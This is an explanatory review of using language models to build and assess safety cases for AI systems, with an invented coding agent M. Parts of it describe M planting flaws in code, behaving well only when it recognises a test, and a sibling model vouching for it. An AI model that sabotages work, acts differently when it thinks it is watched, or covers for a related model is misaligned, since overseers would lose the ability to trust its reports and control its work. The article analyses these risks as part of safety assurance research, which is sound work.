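# Can language models reliably write or criticise safety arguments about other models?

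## Safety arguments and the jobs given to language models

A safety case is a document that argues, claim by claim and with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry have long written them. More recently, AI developers and governments have taken up the idea for large AI models, and researchers have begun using language models to extract claims from reports, draft the argument, look for flaws in it and decide whether it holds. Sometimes the system being assessed is itself a language model. If the help is good, people could supervise AI systems that they cannot check alone, but if it only looks good, they would be relying on one model's poor assessment of another, perhaps closely related, model.

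### Who writes a safety case and who accepts it

The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI researchers have adopted the method. A safety case is a type of assurance case, a term that also covers cases for other properties such as security. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", backed by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. Because of these limits, a case for a braking system on one aircraft does not show that the system would be safe on another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same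 limits, proposing that safety cases for the most capable AI models argue that a model is safe enough in a given operational context.

The organisation that builds a system normally writes the safety case and reviews it first, and a certification authority then accepts or rejects it. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), acceptance means that the authority found no major flaw in the reasoning or weakness in the evidence.

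For frontier AI, the second party is not yet fully established. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) that developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in Britain's rules, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release.

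A large safety case can take months to write. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers must first dig the argument out of the text, which practitioners call industrial archaeology, and some never get much further than the presentation. Reviewers also know less about the system than its builders do, which the people writing the case tend to forget. These difficulties make a language model's help attractive, but they also make its mistakes hard to notice, because someone who delegates the reading of 400 documents is unlikely to read them all to check the model's work.

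### Drawing the argument

It is hard to see in prose how the parts of an argument connect, so engineers draw safety arguments as diagrams. The most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case.

In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and sits in a rectangle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals below it. A "solution", in a circle, refers to a piece of evidence such as a test report. Side boxes hold context, justifications and assumptions. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Solid-headed arrows show support, and the arrows under a goal together represent the author's assertion that everything below it is enough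 to establish it. These arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

SCSC says that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts, and that using it does not make the argument true. A model that produces well-formed GSN has therefore shown only that it can follow the notation's rules.

Other notations serve a similar purpose but use different parts. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has three. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and the argument as the rule that connects them. Claim trees, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* explains to the ministry's project teams, are roughly GSN with fewer symbols. In Eliminative Argumentation, the writer lists reasons why a claim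 might fail, and confidence in the claim grows as evidence removes them.

### An invented example: model M

Later sections reuse the invented example below. An AI company wants its own model, M, to write code inside the company. The safety argument is as follows.

- Top claim: model M is safe to use as an internal coding agent.
- Claim A: M does not plant flaws in the code it writes. Evidence: 10,000 test tasks with no sabotage.
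- Claim B: human review would catch such flaws if M did plant them. Evidence: a trial in which reviewers caught 46 of 50 planted flaws.

Real proposals are structured similarly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. One of its four main claims is that good performance in a training game implies that the agent is mostly honest, which corresponds to Claim A. Another is that the setting can tolerate some errors, which is close to Claim B.

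How much does a clean run of 10,000 tasks establish? Suppose M sabotages each task independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no sabotage in n tasks is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%.

With any higher rate, more than 95% of such test runs would have turned up at least one case.

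Even a rate of 0.03% allows M 300 acts of sabotage over a million tasks. Reviewers who catch 92% of them would miss 24. The 92% comes from only 50 flaws, of which reviewers caught 46, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. At 81%, reviewers would miss 57 of the 300 acts.

The calculation also depends on the unstated assumption that the tests resemble real use. If M behaves well only when it recognises a test, then 10,000 clean tasks put a bound on sabotage during tests but not during real use, and another million tests of the same kind would not change that.

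### Ways to attack it

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. For example, if an engineer finds a backdoor that M wrote last month, Claim A is false.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is sound. In SCSC's example, a driver doing 80 miles an hour seems to be breaking the speed limit until one learns that the car is on a private road. Test recognition undercuts Claim A in the same way, because the 10,000 results are genuine but the claim does not follow from them.

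An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself. Suppose the software that checked M's test tasks would have detected only one planted flaw in ten. The upper bound on the sabotage rate then rises tenfold, to about 0.3%, even if the tests were realistic.

GSN gained symbols for such attacks in 2021, a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross over whatever the challenge defeats. SCSC warns that reviewers can easily challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in the inference from it. The distinction matters because the two faults need different repairs. If the checker was poor, the company should rerun the tests with a better one, but if the model recognised the tests, the company needs another kind of evidence.

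Safety arguments are inductive, so a reviewer determined to undercut one can always think of some circumstance in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. SCSC advises using judgement here, to avoid pursuing a deductive proof that nobody can reach. A language model can generate hundreds of such circumstances with very little effort, so the number of objections it raises is poor evidence of its quality as a critic.

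Reviewers following SCSC's procedure also check for subtler weaknesses in relevance and dependency. Evidence may lack relevance if the company tested the previous version of M instead of this one. Dependency is a problem when two strands of evidence look separate but share a flawed starting point. For example, if a sibling of M both checked the 10,000 test tasks and wrote the 50 flaws for the review trial, the diagram would contain no loop and would pass the structural check. But trust in M would still depend on trust in a near copy of M, an arrangement known as circular trust.

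### Whether safety engineering carries over to AI

Classical safety cases rely on knowledge of how components fail. Engineers have catalogued the ways a pump fails, such as leaking seals and worn bearings, and they can trace the consequences through a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into large ones.

Lee and colleagues list several ways in which AI systems remove it. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training, whereas an aircraft maker would specify them beforehand. Evaluators often lack a stable right answer, so they argue that the system is no worse than an existing baseline that nobody certified. And if an application runs on another company's model, that company may change the model without notice. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise attributes the higher uncertainty of frontier AI to a lack of established theory and practice, and OpenAI's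 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

A pump also works on the test bench much as it will in the plant, but a language model may behave differently once deployed. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by the journalist 卜, describes guidelines under which OpenAI tracks whether models in training recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Even if a model doesn't adjust its behaviour, a problem can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment, as the researcher Joshua Clymer remarks in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. M's possible 300 acts of sabotage in a million tasks are an example.

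Researchers disagree about what follows for the method. Feakins and colleagues at York think that much of safety engineering does carry over, but that AI researchers have borrowed the name without most of the practice. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In established industries, engineers build a safety case from the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. AI safety cases are mostly used to decide whether a finished model may go into use, and they rely on the developer's failure to find problems with it. Feakins and colleagues' targets include *Safety Cases* (2024), an influential early framework by Clymer and colleagues. Under this framework, developers analyse each subsystem separately, such as an agent together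 with the classifier that monitors it, and then analyse how subsystems could cause harm together.

Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how safety arguments are constructed. For example, one published claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack is attached directly to evidence, with no argument connecting the two. By their standard, the case for M is thin because it omits how the company trained M and what would happen after a near miss. The result could be "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

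Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's own safety assurance community, is less sure that the methods work. The usual first steps are to draw a boundary around the system, state its operating conditions and concentrate on its intended use. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. With model M, for example, it is unclear whether the system includes the code that M writes and then runs, or how to state the operating conditions of an agent that can take on almost any programming task. Concentrating on intended use normally sets hostile outsiders aside, but here the possible adversary is M itself, which is inside the boundary.

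Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. On this view, safety cases would rest on unprincipled judgement under commercial pressure, and companies would carry on as before with a stamp of approval.

The two camps probably disagree less than they seem to. Feakins and colleagues concede that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, will likely struggle with general-purpose neural networks. Their better proposals, such as hazard logs and review throughout a system's life, do not need a full theory of how models fail, but putting a trustworthy number on Claim A requires something close to one. Researchers may well develop it in time, since nothing shows the gap to be permanent. Until they do, neither a human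 author nor a language model can fill the gap by writing better, and the main benefit of a well-built case for M is that readers can see exactly what remains unknown.

### Four jobs, and what "reliable" means for each

Yu and colleagues report that language models had already been used to generate, verify, formalise and assess assurance cases, to analyse their meaning and to produce defeaters. Most of these uses involve extracting, drafting, criticising or judging, and a model may do one of these four jobs well and another poorly.

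An extractor reads existing text, such as the test report on M, and marks the claims, the evidence and the support links in it. Researchers call this argument mining. People can annotate the same text, so an answer key exists, and a reliable extractor is one that matches it. Precision is the share of the model's items that are right. Recall is the share of the right items that the model found. F1 combines the two:

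F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If annotators marked 10 support links and a model returned 20, of which 8 were right, its precision would be 40%, its recall 80% and its F1 about 0.53. A model with 80% precision and 40% recall would have the same F1, but the two would not be interchangeable for safety work. A missed link may make a sound claim look unsupported, so that someone has to search for the support, while a false link may make an unsupported claim look sound.

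A drafter writes the safety argument from the evidence. Many different arguments can fit the same evidence, so a draft can't be checked against a single correct answer. A draft is reliable here if the cited documents support its claims, no claim is stronger than the results behind it, and unfavourable results are included. SCSC asks reviewers to check that each item of evidence exists and supports the claim, and adds that a good case cannot be selective. A draft that reported the 46 flaws caught in M's review trial but omitted the 4 missed would fail this standard, even though it contained no false sentence. The safety case format may encourage such omissions. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the worry that a person asked to argue for safety will slide into motivated reasoning, and a model given the same instruction could do likewise.

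A critic looks for defeaters, and a reliable one finds the real flaws (recall) and reports few spurious ones (precision). Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real safety argument, so researchers can measure recall only against flaws that they planted or that experts had already found. Claim B has the same weakness, except that here the reviewer is a model.

A judge decides whether an argument, or a single support link, holds. The obvious test is to compare its verdicts with an expert's, and raw agreement can mislead badly. Suppose an expert examines 100 support links and passes 90. A model that passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

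kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the model that passes everything, expected agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. If a second model passes 90 links, as the expert does, and agrees with the expert on 88 of the 100, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. The second model is the better judge, even though its raw agreement is lower.

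Even a high kappa shows only that the model and the expert reach the same verdicts. Experts disagree with one another about safety arguments, and no settled theory supports any of their views on frontier models. This form of kappa also gives equal weight to wrongly rejecting the case for M, which delays the company, and wrongly accepting it, which lets M work on the company's code.

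## Extracting claims and support links from text

Extraction is the easiest of the four tasks to score, because it has an answer key. But even a perfect extractor recovers only the claims and support links the author asserted, without showing whether the evidence supports those claims.

### From a paragraph to a diagram

*End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction* (Das, Vaibhav and colleagues, 2025) describes one model trained to do all four steps of argument mining. The model finds the pieces of text that belong to the argument, labels each as a claim or a premise, finds the related pairs, and labels each relation as support or attack. In a GSN diagram, the claims would become goals, the premises that report evidence would become solutions, and the support relations would become arrows.

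Suppose the company's report on model M contains this paragraph:

> Model M is safe to use as an internal coding agent. It does not plant flaws in the code it writes, and we found no sabotage in 10,000 test tasks. Human review would catch such flaws anyway. In a trial, reviewers caught 46 of 50. M may have recognised some of the tasks as tests. The tasks ran on our own servers.

An extractor could go wrong at every step.

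1. Finding the pieces: there are six, because the second sentence holds both Claim A and its evidence, and the last sentence is background. A model could easily leave the second sentence whole. Claim A and its evidence would then share one box, with no support link between them for a reviewer to question.
2. Labelling the pieces: "Human review would catch such flaws anyway" is Claim B, but it reads like a statement of fact, and a model might call it a premise. Readers of the diagram would take it for evidence and not ask what supports it.
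3. Finding the links: six pieces form 30 ordered pairs, of which only five are related. A model might attach the 46 caught flaws to Claim A, since both passages concern planted flaws. Claim A would then appear to have two lines of evidence and Claim B none.
4. Labelling the links: the sentence about recognising tests attacks the step from the clean test run to Claim A. It contains no openly negative word, so a model might label it as support and turn a defeater into a reason for trust.

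The last error is realistic. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) compared models from Llama to GPT-5.2 and lists implicit criticism among the things the models commonly misread.

The label "attack" is correct, but it doesn't specify that test recognition is an undercutting defeater, and most annotated collections have no label for that. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has one, but only eight of the paper's 42 textbook arguments contained an undercutting attack, which is too few to show how reliably the system finds them.

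### Scores for each step

The most used collection has 402 student essays, in which annotators marked 6,089 pieces and 3,832 links. Das and colleagues also used 731 public comments on American debt collection rules, with 4,931 pieces and 1,220 links. They fine-tuned (further trained) Flan-T5-Large, a small open model, on part of the annotated text.

Pirozelli and colleagues instead prompted a general model, giving it instructions but no further training. Their system prompts the model to list the pieces of an argument, then identify the main conclusion, then find whatever supports or attacks that conclusion. It repeats the last step for each piece it has attached, and finally tries to place any that remain. They ran it with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini but do not say which model produced the benchmark scores. Besides the essays, they used abstracts of randomised medical trials, and they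 quote the scores of a fine-tuned system from 2022 for comparison.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. A piece counts as found only if its boundaries match the annotators' exactly.

| Text and system | Finding pieces | Labelling pieces | Finding links | Labelling links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, fine-tuned Flan-T5-Large | 87.8 | 79.3 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Essays with nine finer piece labels, same model | 87.2 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
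| Debt collection comments, same model | 73.8 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Essays, prompted GPT | 33.0 | 22.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Essays, prompted GPT given the correct pieces | – | 62.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical abstracts, fine-tuned 2022 system | 70.9 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 38.7 |
| Medical abstracts, prompted GPT | 59.7 | 27.6 | 20.8 | 19.3 |
| Medical abstracts, prompted GPT given the correct pieces | – | 61.9 | 51.5 | 46.2 |

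The very low link score of 0.4 is due largely to the scoring rule. If the model's piece includes a "therefore" that the annotators left out, the piece counts as wrong, and so does every link attached to it. When Pirozelli and colleagues accepted pieces that overlapped by 60%, the score for finding pieces in the essays rose from 33 to about 82. On the textbook arguments, where a person judged whether two pieces meant the same thing, the system scored 76 for finding pieces and got 81% of links right. Those arguments average 332 characters, roughly the length of the paragraph on M. The 81% covers only arguments in which at least two pieces matched.

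The paper unfairly presents the score of 51.5 on medical abstracts as an improvement on the older system's 39.7, since the older system had to identify the pieces of each argument itself.

Debates and informal web text are harder than essays. *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) combined the first two steps by having a model copy out the text and insert tags around claims and premises. Scoring was word by word, so a piece with slightly wrong boundaries earned partial credit. A fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.89 on the essays, 0.71 on transcripts of American presidential debates and 0.56 on web discussions about education. Another model, OPT, did best on the debates, at 0.76. Without fine-tuning, none of the models scored above 0.23. But these are small, old models, and the researchers deliberately left out larger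 ones such as GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show that a strong model needs fine-tuning.

Evidence on legal text is limited and old. *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2024) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not outperform a smaller model specialised in law at labelling pieces of legal text.

Gorur and colleagues tested only the fourth step, by showing models pairs of texts and asking whether one supported or attacked the other. Across ten collections, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 75, against 68 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older type of language model. Later the same year, *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models* (Faugier, Armetta and colleagues, 2024) reported 91 for a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. By 2026, according to Pietroń and colleagues, GPT-5.2 could sort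 arguments from debate websites into for and against with 91.9% accuracy and no fine-tuning. On a collection of web sentences with a third option, "no argument", its accuracy was 78.0%, or 80.4% when its answer was chosen by vote across four wordings of the prompt.

These scores are good, but in each test someone had already chosen the pairs, or at least the topic, and Gorur and colleagues removed unrelated pairs. Most of the work with a safety report is choosing which pairs to examine.

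### Are links harder to find than claims?

Finding support links is mostly harder than labelling the pieces of an argument. The fine-tuned model in the table scores 79 for labelling pieces and 64 for finding links on the essays, and 62 and 36 on the comments. The prompted system's score also drops, even when it is given the correct pieces, although only from 62 to 52 on the short medical abstracts.

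The exception is the version of the essays with nine labels for pieces, such as "statistics", "testimony" and "policy", where the model scored 63 on both classifying pieces and finding links. Telling claims from premises is easier than finding links, but a finer classification can be just as hard. A safety case needs some of those finer distinctions, since GSN separates goals, strategies, assumptions and evidence.

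Part of the gap comes from errors in the first step, because a link can only be right if the pieces at both ends are right. If each piece in the essays independently has an 87.8% chance of being right, both ends are right about 77% of the time (0.878²), so even a perfect linker would score only about 77. The actual score was 64. For the comments, the same rough calculation gives 54, and the actual score was 36. Finding links is therefore hard even when the pieces are right, especially in the comments.

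One reason is that related pairs are rare. An average comment has 6.7 pieces, which form about 39 ordered pairs, but only 1.7 links. Only around 4% of pairs are therefore related, so a model has many chances to add a false link for each real one. Das and colleagues also point to distance, since a claim may appear at the start of a paragraph and its support at the end, with several other pieces in between.

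Once the model has found a link, having to label it as support or attack lowers its score on the essays by only about one point. But support links far outnumber attacks there, so the overall score can be high even when the model does poorly on attacks. In Gorur and colleagues' test, Llama 2 scored 94 on support in the essays and 52 on attack. An extractor like this would recover most of the case for M but lose many of the author's own reservations, so its diagram would make the case look stronger than it does in the report.

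### Disagreement over the answer key

People who annotate arguments disagree about where a piece begins and whether it is a claim or a premise, which limits how well a model can score. Suppose two labels are equally defensible for 10% of the pieces in a text, and the answer key contains only one of them. A reader who understands the text perfectly but has to guess which label the annotators chose will get about half of these wrong and score about 95%.

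A fine-tuned model can exceed this limit by learning the annotators' habits. On the essays, agreement between human annotators corresponds to an F1 of 0.886, and the fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 0.893. Elguendouze and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is better than people, because it was trained on this dataset's annotations. Its lead also depends on the scoring method. Llama 3 reproduced only 92% of the text exactly, and the main scoring method ignored passages it had miscopied. Two other methods, which recovered more of those passages, gave about 0.85, below the human figure.

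A prompted model has the opposite problem, since it has never seen the annotation habits it is scored against. Pirozelli and colleagues found that their system often merged two sentences that the textbook's author had kept apart, with no change in meaning. GPT-5.2 scored 78% on web sentences from a collection whose annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.72, so some of the answers marked wrong are probably readings that another annotator would have accepted. For safety cases, it would help to have two engineers annotate the same report and to publish their agreement next to the model's score.

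### From essays to safety cases

None of these studies scores extraction from a complete safety case, and there are several reasons to expect worse results there than on essays.

The number of possible links grows with the square of the text's length. A safety case of 500 pages, like the air traffic control example that Yu and colleagues cite, would have 2,500 pieces at an assumed five per page, and about 6.2 million ordered pairs. If each piece except the top claim supports one other, 2,499 of those pairs are real links. An extractor that found them all but wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a thousand would add over 6,200 false links, so fewer than three in ten of its links would be real.

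Extractors could avoid testing every pair by working section by section, but then they would miss links between sections. Elguendouze and colleagues split long documents into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and processed each separately. They expect this to have little effect on finding claims and premises, but concede that finding links may need wider context. In a safety case, the test result that supports a claim in chapter 2 may be in an appendix or in one of 400 supporting documents.

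The arguments also differ in structure. In the essays, each piece supports or attacks at most one other, so the argument forms a tree. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes assurance cases as graphs with shared pieces and cross-linked context, drawn under conventions that vary between organisations, and notes that this makes them harder to evaluate than trees. A single test report may support five claims, but an extractor trained on the essays has learned to link each piece to at most one.

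Fine-tuning on one kind of text may not help much with another. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) states in its subtitle that leading models "Learn Datasets, Not Arguments". General models that work from prompts avoid this problem, and the newest ones probably do better than the scores above suggest. But Pirozelli and colleagues saw considerable variation in the diagrams from one run to the next, so two reviewers who ran the same model on the same report could end up with different safety arguments.

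Claims and support links should in some ways be easier to extract from a safety case than from student essays or online comments. Safety case writers often number their claims, use standard headings and state which document supports what, which students and online commenters rarely do. None of these studies has measured how much that helps.

### Turning 285 assurance claims into logic

The most direct test on real assurance material used claims that people had already written down, so the model did not have to find them. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Robin Bloomfield (2025) asked whether Gemini Pro could translate each claim into a triple of subject, verb and object that a program can reason over. Claim B, for example, might become (human review, catches, planted flaws).

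Bloomfield had Gemini convert each of 285 anonymised claims from real cases into a triple and then back into English. The new English matched the original directly for 101 claims (35%). For 148 (52%) the wording differed but the meaning was preserved, and for 36 (13%) the meaning changed or part of it was lost.

The losses are mostly of detail. Gemini shortened "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities" and dropped the clause "necessary to support safe operations" from another claim. It also compressed statements that somebody had carried out an analysis and reached a conclusion. Some of the loss is due to the format, because a triple has no obvious place for a condition or a qualification, and Bloomfield recommends richer formats.

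An error rate of 13%, which would be tolerable in a search tool, means about five altered claims in a safety argument with 40. The lost qualifications are often the ones that limit a claim to what the evidence can support. If "internal" is dropped from the top claim about M, for example, the company has a formal statement that M is safe as a coding agent for anyone.

### What translating back can hide

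Back-translation needs no answer key, and people who can't read logic can still compare the two English sentences. But it tests two translations at once. It reveals an error in the translation into logic only if the translation back into English preserves the error and the reader notices the difference.

The second translation may hide an error made in the first. Suppose the formal version of the top claim has lost the word "internal", but the model that translates it back restores the word because the context describes M as an internal agent. The two English sentences then match even though the formal claim is wrong.

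Ambiguity can also hide an error. "Human review would catch such flaws" could mean most flaws or all of them. If the formal version means all, a model may well translate it back into the original sentence. The translation then looks correct, even though a trial in which reviewers caught 46 of 50 flaws contradicts the formal claim.

Bloomfield gives the example "Threat assessment by system architecture", which has no verb, so Gemini had to supply one. If it wrongly chose "is adequate" where the author meant "is performed", the back-translation would confirm "is adequate" and hide the mistake. The counts of 101, 148 and 36 come from this same check, so some of the 249 claims that passed may contain undetected errors. The 36 may also include sound triples that Gemini garbled during back-translation.

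Both kinds of mistake appear in a later experiment on Texas traffic and wildlife law. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated each rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, then checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. This check needs no human comparison, but it doesn't use the original rule either. If the first translation drops a condition, the English and the second formal version lack it too, and the solver finds the two formal versions equivalent. A separate language model compared the English texts and judged that about 16% of the rules that passed had changed in meaning, though this measure is noisy.

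False alarms were common. One of the researchers read 25 of the formal rules without knowing the solver's verdict and judged 13 of the 14 passing rules to be faithful, but also judged 8 of the 11 failing rules to be faithful. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many failures arise in the later translations.

Back-translation catches more mismatches when the model describing the formal statement can't see the original requirement. *claimcheck* (2026), by Amster, Baker and colleagues, tested this on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement, some of them deliberately mismatched. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the formal statement without seeing the requirement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the description with the requirement. The system caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the mismatches when Haiku could see the requirement, which is consistent with Haiku describing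 what the statement should mean instead of what it does mean.

The blind method scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than asking Sonnet a single question that included both texts and the same list of hints. The score is the average of the share of good pairs accepted and the share of bad pairs caught. Most of the gain came from accepting more good pairs. The method caught fewer bad pairs in three of the four formal languages, including Lean, where the share caught fell from 96% to 88%. That is a bad trade for a safety reviewer, who would usually prefer a false alarm to a missed error. The advantage may also fade as models improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a variant of the method in which the judge also saw the formal statement did about as well as the single question with hints.

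Another remedy is to compare the texts clause by clause. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) checks in both directions whether each clause of one text has a counterpart in the other. That should expose a dropped "internal", unless the back-translator has restored it. The paper also cautions that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign that the first translation was correct.

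All of these tests used single rules, claims or theorems, each short enough to read at a glance. Even when a translation passes, Amrollahi and colleagues advise against including it in safety case documentation unless an expert in formal methods has independently reviewed it.

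## Support links that the evidence does not bear out

A language model writing a safety argument may cite a document for a claim although the document does not exist, contains something else or has no bearing on the claim. This is called hallucinated support, and it is easy to overlook because a bad citation looks just like a good one. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a finding by van Dort and Heuss that whether a model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

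### Four kinds of bad link

Suppose a model drafts the safety case for M. It could go wrong in any of these ways:

- Fabricated source: the draft cites "Red-team report 7" for Claim A, and nobody ever wrote such a report.
- Misreported source: the draft cites the review trial for the statement that reviewers caught 49 of 50 planted flaws. The trial took place, but they caught 46.
- Misplaced evidence: the 10,000 clean tasks are real, but the company ran them on the previous version of M.
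- Insufficient evidence: the clean run is genuine and concerns the right version, but the draft rests Claim A on it alone. "M does not plant flaws" means a rate of zero, and the run is compatible with a rate of up to 0.03%.

A reviewer can catch a fabricated source by looking it up in a database, and a misreported one by opening the document. To find misplaced evidence, the reviewer has to know which version, tasks and conditions the claim is about. The document doesn't show whether the evidence is sufficient, because that depends on what the company wants to do with the claim.

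*Understanding before verifying* (2026) proposes a grading scheme for academic citations that treats an unrelated or misreported source as a major error and a claim that goes beyond its source as a minor one. That ranking is doubtful for safety cases. A fabricated report is embarrassing but easy to find, while Claim A, if it goes beyond its evidence, may pass review and lead the company to let M work on its code.

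### How auditors check a link

Auditors split the text into claims and pair each with its citations. They then retrieve the cited passages and check whether they entail the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passages must accept the claim too. For example, the record of M's review trial entails that reviewers caught over 90% of the planted flaws in that trial, but not that reviewers catch over 90% of flaws in general.

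The judge is usually another language model. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its judge to preserve every condition, date and denominator, not to supply missing premises, and to count a source that backs only part of a claim as partial support.

Two scores summarise the results. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by the citations given. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. If a draft makes 40 claims that need a citation and the citations fully support 34, its recall is 85%. If 45 of its 50 citations contribute support, its precision is 90%. A drafter could raise recall by attaching five documents to every claim, but precision would fall and the reviewer would have more to read.

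Small choices in the method can change the scores greatly. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that showing the judge only the beginning of each source inflates the apparent rate of unsupported claims severalfold. The judges also make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight of them on a deliberately hard set in which only 18% of citations supported their claims. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the differences were not statistically significant.

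### Why entailment does not settle sufficiency

Clean test tasks cannot entail that M never plants flaws, however many there are, so a strict entailment test rejects the link to Claim A whether the company ran 10 tasks or 10,000. A lenient test, which requires only that the evidence broadly back the claim, would probably accept the link in both cases. Yet 10 clean tasks are compatible with a sabotage rate of up to 26%, whereas the same calculation gives a limit of 0.03% for 10,000.

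The drafter could weaken Claim A to "M sabotaged none of 10,000 test tasks", which the evidence does entail. But this only moves the gap to the next step of the argument, from the weaker claim to "M is safe to use as an internal coding agent". Somebody still has to decide what sabotage rate the company can tolerate and whether the tests resemble M's real work.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) takes a similar distinction from the legal scholar Pardo, who treats relevance as a property of a single exhibit and sufficiency as a property of the whole record. A checker that scores passages one at a time will therefore miss some gaps. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) cites work showing that such a checker cannot detect missing steps or unresolved conflicts.

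Models have also done badly when the right answer is that the evidence is inadequate. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites the second AVeriTeC competition in automated fact-checking, in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Newer models may do better, but large models given too little information have tended to answer anyway.

### Fewer invented sources, many unsupported claims

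Fabricated sources seem to have become rarer. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), six models supplied references for the same 63,944 passages. A database search matched 40% of the references from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, to real works, compared with 71% for GPT-5.1 and 82% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Most of the unmatched references sampled from Haiku and from GPT-5.1 were invented or had the wrong title. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders found that ChatGPT-5 had invented 195 (7%) of the 2,736 references it supplied for 70 orthopaedic recommendations. The tests differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of the trend. Half of ChatGPT-5's references still contained some error, most often a wrong identification number.

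Fabricated references have nevertheless become more common in the published literature, presumably because far more authors now use models. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports one count in which one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

It is much harder for models to ensure that the real sources they cite support their claims. In SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of medical answers, Wu and colleagues found that the cited sources failed to fully support 50–90% of the responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figure for whole responses is higher because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported.

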